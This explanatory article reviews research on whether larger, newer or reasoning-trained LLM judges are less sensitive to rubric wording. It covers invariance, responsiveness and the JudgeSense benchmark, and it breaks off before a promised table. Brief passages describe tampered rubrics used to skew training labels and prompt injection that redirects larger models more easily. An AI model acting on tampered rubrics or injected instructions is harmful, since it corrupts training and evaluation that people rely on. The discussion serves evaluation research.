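# Are stronger and reasoning-trained AI judges less sensitive to rubric wording?

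## Judges, rubrics and two kinds of sensitivity

An AI judge, called an "LLM-as-a-judge" in the research literature, is a language model that grades the work of other language models. It reads an instruction and one or more answers, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers rely on judges because much of what they want from a model has no answer key. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but not whether medical advice is complete or whether a software agent respected a customer's privacy. The people who can check such things are slow and expensive.

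An AI judge applies a rubric, which is a written set of criteria, thresholds and scale descriptions. Two people who want the same thing will word their rubrics differently. Ideally, a judge's verdicts would change when the rubric's requirements change, but not when only the wording does. Judges fall short in both respects. Whether larger, newer or reasoning-trained judges do better is an open question, and the measurements conflict, partly because researchers use "stronger" and "sensitive" to mean several different things.

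### Verdicts, and where they go

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks one. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), the judge returns only the letter A or B, under either a rubric that asks for the better response or a strict one that rejects a response for any material error. In pass-or-fail grading, the judge checks one answer against one criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, give the example of a patient whose blood pressure stays high on ACE inhibitors. The criterion requires a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose, so an answer that suggests 12.5 mg of hydrochlorothiazide passes. The other common format is a score, typically from 1 to 5, with a short description of what each number means.

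A safety policy is also a rubric when a judge has to apply it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judges six grounds for calling an AI agent's behaviour unsafe, including helping with illegal activity and sharing more user data than the user had authorized.

Some verdicts only fill in a leaderboard. Others become training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and their comparisons steer its training; in training from AI feedback, a judge takes over the comparing. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace the use of explicit written criteria to Constitutional AI, a method from 2022 in which a fixed list of principles guides the feedback. A verdict can reach the trained model in more than one way. The judge may score an answer on each criterion,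 with the weighted sum as the reward:

r(x, y) = w₁ · s(c₁, x, y) + … + w_K · s(c_K, x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, c₁ to c_K the criteria, s the judge's score on a criterion and w that criterion's weight. Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more likely. Alternatively the judge picks the better of two answers, and a method such as direct preference optimization shifts the model toward the winner and away from the loser.

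Leading developers work this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, describes rubric-guided training data for tasks that are hard to verify, with a generative model as the grader. Small teams can do this too. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a demonstration run in which a Gemini 3 Flash judge scored answers against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and its score was used directly as the reward. The number of validation answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the judging cost about $12.

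A change in the rubric can therefore affect the trained model. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same health questions with the same recipe, and varied only the rubrics behind the reward. One set of rubrics produced higher scores on held-out questions at every checkpoint, as graded against expert-written criteria. A rubric edit can also do harm. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) had one judge label pairs of answers twice, under an original rubric and under an edited one that looked fine on a benchmark, and trained a Llama model on each set of labels. When a separate model compared the two trained models, it preferred the one from the edited rubric only 24% to 43% of the time, depending on the data. That edit was deliberate, but an innocent edit would affect the trained model through the same process.

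### One rubric, four versions

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a trip and tells it that it may give passport details to whichever companies need them. The agent sends the passport number to a hotel. A judge has to pass or fail the agent under one of these rubrics, the first three of which follow examples from Weng and colleagues:

- **Original:** "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."
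- **Reworded:** "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent."
- **Stricter:** An agent that shares any user data fails, unless the user authorized that exact recipient.
- **Reversed:** The agent passes only if it shared private information without verified authorization.

The agent passes under the original version because the user gave permission, and it should pass under the reworded version for the same reason. It should fail under the stricter version because the user never named the hotel. It should also fail under the reversed version, which nobody would adopt as a policy but is a good test of whether the judge is following the text at all.

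The second version is an *equivalent rewording*, which changes the rubric's words, order or numbering but not its meaning. The stricter and reversed versions are *real edits*, which change what the rubric requires. A judge shows *invariance* if it keeps the same verdict after an equivalent rewording, and *responsiveness* if it changes its verdict in the intended direction after a real edit.

A responsive judge changes only the verdicts that the new rubric should change. If the user had given no permission at all, the agent would fail under the original rubric and should still fail under the stricter version; only the reversal should change the outcome. How many verdicts a stricter rubric should change depends on how many cases fall between the old threshold and the new one. A low flip rate (the share of items whose verdict changes when only the rubric or instruction has changed) may therefore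 be correct after a modest edit. After a full reversal, a low flip rate is wrong, at least on clear cases.

Researchers also need to check that rewrites are equivalent to their sources. Weng and colleagues asked three annotators to compare each rewrite with its source on six points: the force of the prohibition, its scope, its exceptions, who bears the burden of proof, the default verdict when the evidence is unclear, and the level of risk implied. A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators found all six unchanged, and 97% of the rewrites intended to be equivalent passed at the first attempt. Moving an exception to the front of a policy was acceptable, but rewriting a policy to open with safe behaviour instead of unsafe behaviour was not, because it can change the verdict in a doubtful case.

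This check is about as careful as such checks get, but a pedantic reader could still object to the example above, because "confidential data" is arguably narrower than "private information". A judge that changes its verdict over that wording may be making an error, or it may be responding to a difference in meaning that the annotators missed.

### Four kinds of judge

Invariance and responsiveness can come apart, which leaves four kinds of judge. On the hotel case they might behave like this:

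| Judge | Original | Reworded | Stricter | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and responsive | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Steady because it ignores the rubric | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Responsive but unsteady | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Neither steady nor responsive | pass | fail | pass | pass |

An experimenter who only rewords the rubric sees just the first two columns of verdicts, which are identical for the best judge and the judge that ignores its instructions. Low sensitivity to the rubric is therefore not enough to show that a judge is good.

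Bagaria and colleagues found a judge that usually kept its verdict when the grading criteria were reversed. They took 1,000 health conversations, held the answers fixed and had another model reverse the criteria, with a manual check of the results. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024. Still, such a judge could easily look robust in a study of paraphrases. Its verdict also reversed in only 37.7% of pairs when the rubric stayed the same and an answer written to satisfy it was replaced with one written to violate it.

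The opposite mistake is to assume that a judge followed the rubric every time its verdict flips after an edit that changes the rubric's meaning. The third judge in the table may be applying the stricter rubric, or it may change its verdict whenever the wording changes, and one item isn't enough to tell which. Over many items, the direction of the flips helps distinguish the two, since a stricter rubric should turn passes into fails and almost never the reverse. Running each prompt more than once also helps, because judges change some verdicts even when the prompt is identical.

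Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, formalize this point by describing a judge with two probabilities. S is the chance that its verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and R is the chance that its verdict changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same answer has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both judges are useless, but averaging S and R gives each a score of 0.5, so any pass mark based on the average would pass both or neither.

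The choice of pass mark can also distort a comparison between a strong judge and a weak one. Suppose both give scores out of 10, which the experimenter converts to pass or fail. With a very low pass mark, nearly everything passes, so verdicts rarely change, whether or not they should. Moving the mark trades invariance against responsiveness, and a worse judge can show higher responsiveness simply because its mark is at a more sensitive point. Chen and colleagues therefore compare judges at similar levels of invariance. Across seven judges deciding whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits and changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. These edits were to the claims, with the criterion fixed, so the figures don't carry over to rubrics, but the reason for comparing judges at similar invariance does.

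### What "stronger" can mean

The simplest meaning of "stronger" is having more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky set of paired answers, accuracy rose from 46% at 1.7 billion parameters to 62% at 4 billion and 68% at 32 billion. On PandaLM, another set, the largest judge did no better than the smallest (77% against 78%).

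"Stronger" can also mean a later generation. The same study compared successive MiniMax releases, M2 to M2.7, and found no statistically significant gain from any release to the next. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), where judges grade how well documents answer a search query, which Qwen generation judged best depended on the prompt. Under one of the two prompts, Qwen2.5-7B matched the reference grades exactly on 48% of items in one collection, Qwen3-8B on 15% and Qwen3.5-9B on 56%. Under the other, Qwen2.5-7B did better than both successors.

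Model size and generation often change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in judging. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied three model updates using judges that scored research proposals. Two updates kept the size fixed, and the third, Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, went from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than its predecessor, and the new Gemma judge was possibly stricter. Both got better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, while the new Mistral judge got much worse.

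A model's product tier is distinct from its generation and its size. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model clearly improves on Sonnet 4.6 but trails the company's Opus and Mythos-class models in almost all cases. Developers don't usually publish parameter counts for such models, so researchers studying commercial judges can rarely tell whether size made the difference.

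Another measure is accuracy as a judge, meaning agreement with human or expert verdicts. This is closest to what users of judges want, but it doesn't give a single ranking. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Accuracy under one fixed rubric also doesn't show whether a judge's verdicts would change if someone rewrote that rubric.

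### What "reasoning" can mean

Reasoning training changes a model by rewarding it, usually through reinforcement learning, for working through problems at length before it answers. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes judges that learned to reason in detail this way from earlier ones that write out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) without that training.

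A thinking mode, set when the judge runs, makes the model write out reasoning before its verdict instead of answering directly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion parameters as separate judges. Comparing the two versions at each size comes close to a controlled test of reasoning, since size and model family match. The comparison is best controlled when both versions use the same weights, because separately trained versions also differ in their training.

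Reasoning effort is a setting within the thinking mode that controls how much a reasoning-trained model thinks before it answers. Raising it does not change the model's weights, whereas reasoning training does. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reflects this distinction by covering "extended and adaptive thinking modes" in a separate section from training data and process. Reasoning training could therefore make a large difference even if a study finds that high effort makes none.

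Finally, a judge can be prompted to give an explanation before its verdict. This works with any judge because what a language model has already written affects what it writes next. A prompt can also forbid an explanation. The judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* have the instruction "Do not explain", and although one rubric includes an instruction to check the evidence internally before choosing, a one-character reply leaves no room to write the check down. A good explanation also doesn't guarantee a good verdict. The Mistral judge that Zhang and Yang tested wrote a specific rationale for each proposal, then gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

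## Three views of what strength does to a judge

There are three main views of how strength affects a judge's sensitivity to its rubric. On the *invariance view*, stronger judges understand the rubric better, so rewording it changes fewer of their verdicts. On the *no-trend view*, sensitivity depends on the particular model and task, and strength doesn't predict it. On the *responsiveness view*, stronger judges follow the rubric more closely, so a tampered rubric (one edited to push verdicts in a direction its owner did not intend) changes their verdicts more. The invariance and responsiveness views can both be true, since a judge might ignore rewordings that preserve the rubric's meaning and still follow every edit that changes it. Much of the argument for all three views comes from research on how language models respond to prompts in general, so applying it to judges requires a further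 inference.

### Stronger judges are steadier

The simplest argument for the invariance view is that a model should treat "must not share" and "is prohibited from disclosing" the same way once it has learned that they mean the same thing. Developers also train models on instructions in many wordings. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training makes it surprising that so many studies find models highly sensitive to phrasing.

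*ProSA* (2024) found that the more probability a model put on its answer, the less the answer depended on the prompt. If stronger models are more confident, they should therefore also be steadier. *EconEvals* (2025), a set of tests of economic decision-making, predicted that the six frontier models it tested would be steady, citing earlier evidence that robustness grows with scale. It varied a person's name across 36 versions of a prompt and found no significant effect on the score, while the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance. This fits the invariance view, but it's a weak test, because changing a name alters a prompt much less than rewording a rubric does, and the experiment had no small models for comparison.

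For judges specifically, Weng and colleagues conclude from one frontier model that capability improves invariance, though they add that a single judge can't establish how the two relate. Reasoning might also help, because a judge that works through the criteria before answering has a chance to notice that two wordings set the same requirement. *RubricEval* (2026) found that explicit reasoning makes judges more accurate on individual criteria, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their verdicts stay the same when a rubric is reworded.

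Hua and colleagues go further and argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity was never real. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve prompt templates for each, and scored the answers by two methods. The rigid method applied fixed rules, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer options or extracting the answer from an expected format. For the flexible method, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and used it to judge whether the response matched the correct answer.

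How much results varied across templates depended heavily on the scoring method. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Using the judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On the MATH benchmark, where the fixed rules could recognize equivalent expressions, their results were about as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore came from rigid scoring, and well-designed rules could avoid it.

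This is good evidence that average scores are steadier than people thought, but individual answers still changed with the template. For each benchmark, three annotators checked one model's answers to 50 questions under all twelve templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. On the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template, but the average changed little because gains and losses roughly cancelled. This matters for judges because training uses their verdicts one at a time.

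Hua and colleagues repeated the exercise with two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the standard deviation fell from 14 points under rigid scoring to 2 with the judge. They conclude that the variability was an artifact of scoring rather than a problem that recent models fixed, so their result also doesn't support the view that stronger models are steadier.

The main limitation for the question of rubrics is that Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts to the models being tested, while the judge's instructions stayed essentially the same apart from small adjustments for each benchmark. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge barely changed the results on ARC-Challenge, but this changed the judge, not its rubric. The judge also had the correct answer, which makes its job far easier than applying a rubric to open-ended work. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make a similar point in *JudgeSense*,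 arguing that Hua and colleagues compared ways to score a model and that the scorer's dependence on its own instructions still needs to be measured.

Their warning about rigid scoring still applies here. If a reworded rubric causes a judge to format its reply differently, a careless experimenter will count a parsing failure as a change of verdict. In the test by Weng and colleagues, one judge's estimated sensitivity more than triples if malformed replies are counted as changes of verdict.

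### Strength does not predict steadiness

Many comparisons support the no-trend view because the bigger model was no less sensitive to its prompt. *POSIX* (2024) found that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was significantly more sensitive than the 1-billion version on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and about equally sensitive on open-ended instructions. It concludes that accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for Llama-2 chat models. As size increased from 7 to 70 billion parameters, average performance rose, but so did the standard deviation across prompts, from 0.133 to 0.156. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. Rigid scoring may explain some of these older results.

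Newer models don't show a consistent trend with size either. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) varied the format of questions about images. The deviation in accuracy fell from 7.1 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to 2.6 in the 32-billion version, but rose from 3.9 points in the smaller Gemma-3 model to 5.9 in the 27-billion version.

Bellibatlu and colleagues note a plausible mechanism for this, which is that one phrasing may suit a particular model because of how often it appeared in the training data or how the model splits text into pieces. Models from one developer share data and training methods, so they may also share a weakness. Neither problem necessarily improves as models grow.

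The Mistral judge, for example, gave 90% of research proposals the same score. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased its rubric without changing the meaning, the share with the most common score fell to between 50% and 73%, depending on the sampling temperature. They describe this sensitivity as specific to the new model, so an update had introduced the weakness. Weng and colleagues likewise found that different judges changed their verdicts on mostly different items, which suggests that the problem depends more on the combination of model and wording than on the wording itself.

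Bellibatlu and colleagues studied 25 judges and report that parameter count did not predict stability within a model family. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales and also say that scaling up did not help.

The no-trend view can mean that size or release date is a poor guide when choosing between particular judges or, more strongly, that strength makes no difference even on average. Most of this evidence supports only the weaker claim, because a comparison of two or three models per family could easily miss a modest average improvement.

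### Stronger judges follow the rubric further

The responsiveness view is inferred from research on other tasks. Several findings suggest that stronger judges are easier to sway with a tampered rubric, though none of that research makes the claim outright.

The clearest evidence comes from *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). The experimenters showed models worked examples with the labels flipped, such as positive reviews marked "negative" and negative ones marked "positive". Large models picked up the flipped labels, and so scored below chance against the true ones, while small models kept using the labels in their ordinary sense. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested small models again and found that they matched inverted labels on 52% to 53% of movie reviews, roughly what guessing would produce. A judge given a reversed rubric faces a similar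 task. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested mostly failed to reverse its verdicts, as this pattern would predict.

Developers also describe their newer models as more responsive to instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more to the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) than earlier models did. An instruction such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" may now make them overuse the tool, so the guide recommends calmer language. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts "in a literal and thorough manner". OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* says that because GPT-5 follows instructions better, it can struggle with vague or conflicting ones.

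These guides are about tools and coding, but they suggest how the responsiveness view could conflict with the invariance view. The shouted instruction and the calm one arguably mean the same thing, yet a more responsive model behaves differently under each. A judge that gives weight to every word could therefore be less consistent when a rubric is reworded, because it treats stylistic choices as requirements.

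Research on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes, provides a looser analogy. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) found that larger models more reliably dropped their assigned task and followed the hidden instruction. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) found that the best instruction follower in a series of Llama models was also the easiest to redirect, although defensive training reduced the problem at every size. A tampered rubric is arguably harder to resist than an injection because it sits where the judge's legitimate instructions belong, so training a model to distrust instructions in the wrong place wouldn't obviously help.

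The best argument against the responsiveness view is that judges apply standards of their own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that judges often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt. If stronger judges have firmer standards, a tampered rubric might change their judgments less. They may also be better at detecting a strange rubric. Greater strength could therefore increase both a judge's tendency to follow the rubric and its tendency to resist it, and general evidence about instruction following doesn't settle which effect is larger.

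### Why a steadier judge may be no less sensitive

A small model helps show what these views disagree about. It is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates for any real judge.

Suppose a judge has a margin on each item, positive if it leans toward a pass and negative if it leans toward a fail. The further the margin is from zero, the clearer the item is to the judge. The rubric's wording adds a shift to the margin, and the judge passes the item if the total is above zero. A shift of −1 turns a pass into a fail if the margin is 0.5, but changes nothing if the margin is 2.

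Now suppose that margins across items follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation t, and that each wording adds an independent normal shift to each item, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The totals under two wordings share the margin but not the shift, so their correlation is t²/(t² + s²). The chance that they have opposite signs, which means that the two verdicts disagree, is then

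P(disagree) = arccos(t² / (t² + s²)) / π

A judge with t = 3s gives different verdicts under the two wordings on about 14% of items, and a judge with t = 5s does so on about 9%. The second judge looks steadier, but s may be the same for both, in which case rewording moves them equally and the second judge finds the items clearer. A judge with the first judge's margins and shifts 40% smaller would also have a flip rate of 9%. Flip rates depend only on the ratio of t to s, so they can't distinguish these two explanations.

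Which explanation is right matters when the judge moves to a new task, though someone who only wants stable verdicts on one set of items may not care. If the judge was stable because it knew the subject well, its margins may shrink on an unfamiliar subject, and rewording the rubric will then flip its verdicts again. Stability is more likely to carry over if it came from rewording causing smaller shifts.

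To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to compare items with the same margin. The next table shows how often two wordings disagree on a single item, for a judge whose shifts are typically of size s and for one whose shifts are half as large.

| Item's margin | Shifts of size s | Shifts of size s/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50% | 50% |
| s | 27% | 4% |
| 2s | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 3s | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

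An exact tie flips half the time no matter how small the shifts are, so the most borderline items provide little information about sensitivity to wording. Very clear items rarely flip for either judge, which leaves moderately clear items as the most informative.

Some evidence suggests that judges behave roughly like this. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and inconsistency rose most on already borderline questions. The test covered only ten questions and two judges.

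De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, apply the same idea to social pressure on a much larger scale. They measured the margin by which each of 56 open models preferred a true answer to a false one, then added pressure toward the false answer, such as a claim that an expert endorsed it. A model flips when the pressure shifts its preference by more than its margin. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, cut flips from 23.3% to 16.3% on identical items, mainly by widening the margins. How far pressure moved each model, relative to that model's own spread of margins, did not detectably change.

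Size had a somewhat different effect. Larger models had wider margins with or without instruction tuning, but under pressure the larger tuned models moved less, while the larger models without that tuning moved slightly more. These results concern social pressure rather than rubric wording, so they don't favour any of the three views about judges. They do show that both explanations for a lower flip rate, wider margins and less movement, occur in practice and that experimenters can separate them.

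When a judge answers with a single letter, the probabilities of A and B give a usable margin. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* records these probabilities under both its standard and strict rubrics. Comparing margins between judges takes more care, because one model may simply give more extreme probabilities than another. In the sycophancy study, the margins of instruction-tuned models were 3.9 times as spread out as those of their untuned counterparts.

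The model leaves out the judge's own noise, which experimenters estimate by sending the same prompt twice. It also assumes that shifts average out across items. A wording that merely sounds stern might push every item toward a fail, and the resulting flips would look like a response to a real edit.

### What each view predicts

Real edits fit into the same model. Suppose that a stricter rubric lowers every margin by d. Ignoring shifts from wording, the items that change from pass to fail are those with margins between 0 and d. Take a weaker judge with t = 3 and d = 3, in units of s, and compare it with three possible stronger judges, all with t = 5:

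| Judge | d | Flips after rewording | Flips after the stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge | 3 | 14% | 34% |
| Stronger, and sharper about everything | 5 | 9% | 34% |
| Stronger, but more set in its verdicts | 3 | 9% | 23% |
| Stronger, and more responsive to the rubric | 7.5 | 9% | 43% |

Rewording the rubric isn't enough to distinguish the three stronger judges. The sharper judge is the best outcome under the invariance view, while the judge with fixed verdicts is a disappointing outcome that also fits that view. The last judge fits the responsiveness view. Its 43% flip rate isn't necessarily too high, since the weaker judge may have reacted too little.

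The views then make different predictions about what happens as judges get stronger:

| View | Rewording, clear items | Rewording, borderline items | Real edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Flips nearly disappear | Flips fall, except on near ties | Verdicts follow the change in meaning |
| No-trend | Some strong judges still flip on particular wordings | Flip rates vary by model and task | Responses vary by model and task |
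| Responsiveness | Few flips, unless the new words read as a new requirement | Flips may rise if the judge gives weight to tone | Larger response, including to a tampered rubric |

The invariance and no-trend views differ most clearly in their predictions for items with equal margins. If stronger judges flip less often on those items, across several model families, the strong form of the no-trend view is wrong. If they flip less often only because they find more items clear, the invariance view is right about the flip rate but wrong about the reason. Another test is whether steadiness transfers between tasks. On the no-trend view, the steadiest judge under one rubric may be among the least steady under another.

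Testing the responsiveness view requires a different experiment, in which the rubric rewards something the judge would not otherwise favour. The best test is to reverse the criteria on clear items, where the judge's own standards and the rubric differ most. Results from subtler edits are harder to interpret, because a judge might miss the edit, or notice it and give it little weight. If stronger judges' decisions change no more than weaker judges' under either kind of edit, the responsiveness view is wrong, even if the stronger judges follow instructions well elsewhere.

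## Rewording the instruction: judge size, generation and noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues built the JudgeSense benchmark to measure how rewording instructions affects judges. It covers 25 judges from eight developers, enough to compare sizes and generations within several model families, which isn't possible in most studies of judges.

Many online summaries still describe an earlier version of the work, which Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn. Earlier versions had serious faults. In paired comparisons the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer looked perfectly consistent. One factuality instruction swapped the meanings of yes and no, so a judge that answered both wordings correctly looked inconsistent. The claim that the task matters more than the judge was based on three models from a single developer. Bellibatlu and colleagues also claimed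 that the newest models were the least consistent, but the current results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

### What JudgeSense measures

The benchmark has 880 items, all from collections that people had already labelled:

| Task | Items | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | Says whether a statement is correct, yes or no |
| Coherence | 250 | Rates a text from 1 to 5 |
| Relevance | 250 | Picks the passage that better fits a search query about COVID |
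| Preference | 130 | Picks the better of two answers to a question |

Each task has five wordings of its instruction, and each item comes with two of them. For coherence, one wording is an instruction to rate the text from 1 to 5, and another is the question "How coherent is the following text?" followed by the same scale. These instructions are one to three short sentences long. A full rubric with several criteria and exceptions can be reworded in many more places, so the results may understate the effect of rewording longer rubrics.

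To separate the effect of wording from the judge's own noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues also sent the prompts a second time, unchanged, and measured how often the two verdicts matched. This is the judge's *repeat agreement*. Their main result is the difference:

ΔJSS = agreement across wordings − repeat agreement

JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score, although a high JSS means high agreement. A ΔJSS of −0.10 means that rewording the instruction reduced agreement by ten percentage points more than the judge's own noise would. The judge's *excess sensitivity* is ΔJSS with the sign reversed.

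Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) use the same subtraction in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* to measure the effect of misleading cues, such as a note that most people prefer one of the answers. They point out that it can understate the effect on an inconsistent judge, because a random change of verdict can undo a change that the cue caused. They consider the error small for their own judges, which were mostly consistent, but several of the judges in JudgeSense were not.

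### Why noise hides sensitivity

Take one item, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the judge gives each possible answer under the first wording. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities under the second. If the calls are independent, the chance that one verdict under each wording agrees is Σ pₖqₖ. The chance that two verdicts under the same wording agree is Σ pₖ² for the first and Σ qₖ² for the second, and repeat agreement is the average of these. Subtracting gives

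expected ΔJSS = Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²

Some examples for a pass-or-fail judge show how this behaves:

| Chance of pass/fail, first wording | Second wording | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.42 | 0.58 | −0.16 |
| 60/40 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.01 |
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

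In the first two rows, the rewording reverses the judge's favoured verdict, but the judge that always switches scores −1, while the one that moves from 70/30 to 30/70 scores only −0.16. A judge that picks verdicts at random gets a perfect score of 0.

The first two rows could describe the same model at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among its possible answers, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A judge that answers 70/30 and then 30/70 at an ordinary temperature would answer 100/0 and then 0/100 at temperature zero. Its measured sensitivity would be about six times as large, although the rewording had the same effect on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 24 of their 25 judges at temperature zero, which removes most of this problem but not all of it, because hosted models often vary a little even then.

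Squaring the difference also makes many small shifts count for much less than a few large ones. If a rewording lowers the chance of a pass by ten points on every item, ΔJSS is −0.01. If it completely reverses the verdict on a tenth of the items and leaves the rest unchanged, ΔJSS is −0.10. Someone who averages verdicts over a dataset may care more about the first case, because every shift goes in the same direction.

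Two judges on the coherence task show how misleading ΔJSS can be on its own:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | ΔJSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.720 | 0.742 | −0.022 |

ΔJSS shows almost no sensitivity to wording in the DeepSeek judge and high sensitivity in Haiku. But the DeepSeek judge gave different scores to identical prompts about a quarter of the time, so its agreement had little room to fall when the wording changed. Haiku was still more consistent than the DeepSeek judge across rewordings. We can't tell from these numbers whether the DeepSeek judge is insensitive to wording or its noise hides a real sensitivity.

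Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret results with repeat agreement below 0.90, which excludes 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task. The cutoff is sensible but not neutral, because repeat agreement is part of ΔJSS. They also report the averages without the cutoff, and the conclusions hold either way.

The same thing happened when Haiku ran inside an agent harness, software that wraps a model to carry out longer jobs. The harness sent items in batches of fifty and did not let the experimenters set the temperature. On coherence, Haiku's agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, but its repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684, so its ΔJSS shrank from −0.206 to −0.124. Measured sensitivity fell by 40% to 86% across the four tasks, while the verdicts became less consistent on all of them. A developer who tests a judge by direct calls and then runs it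 in a harness could be relying on a sensitivity figure that no longer applies.

For someone who plans to send each prompt once, the relevant measure is agreement across wordings, which includes the noise. ΔJSS is the better measure of whether the wording itself affects the judge, but it can be trusted only if repeat agreement is high.

A better method, though it takes more calls, is to send each prompt many times and compare the judge's usual verdict under each wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI judges needed 11 repeats on average on closely matched answers before a majority vote had a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 repeats. JudgeSense used two calls per prompt, which is enough to estimate noise across a dataset but not to learn a judge's usual verdict on an item.

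### How much rewording matters

Averaged over the judges with usable results, ΔJSS was −0.181 on coherence, −0.057 on factuality, −0.045 on preference and −0.034 on relevance. The formula above can't give an expected value above zero, so the size of these averages matters, not their negative sign.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of less than 0.02 as too small to matter in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from one developer are not independent evidence, and seven of the 25 judges come from Alibaba, so they also correct for shared developers. After that correction, the loss clearly exceeds the threshold for coherence and factuality, narrowly misses it for preference, and falls well below it for relevance.

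Most of the gap between coherence and the other tasks comes from coherence's five-point scale. A trivial rewording can move a borderline score from a 3 to a 4, whereas the other tasks offer only two answers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss on coherence fell by 59%, from 0.181 to 0.074. A different cutoff would have removed a different share. The remaining loss was still about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

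This also means the small losses on the two-answer tasks are not very reassuring. If a rewording takes a judge from 95% sure of a pass to 60% sure, the judge still returns a pass at temperature zero and counts as unaffected. The same shift would change the verdict only if the item were a little closer to the pass/fail threshold.

Judges also performed worst on coherence. The best judge matched the human rating on 45% of items, while always answering "4" would have matched on 35%. On relevance, where rewording had the least effect, all 25 judges cleared the accuracy threshold. These results roughly fit the idea that wording mainly changes verdicts on items that are unclear to the judge, but the tasks used different scales, so comparing them is a weak test.

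### Larger judges in the same family

The cleanest test of judge size in JudgeSense compares three Qwen3 models of the same generation, all from one provider. The table gives agreement across wordings, with ΔJSS in brackets. An asterisk marks results with repeat agreement below 0.90.

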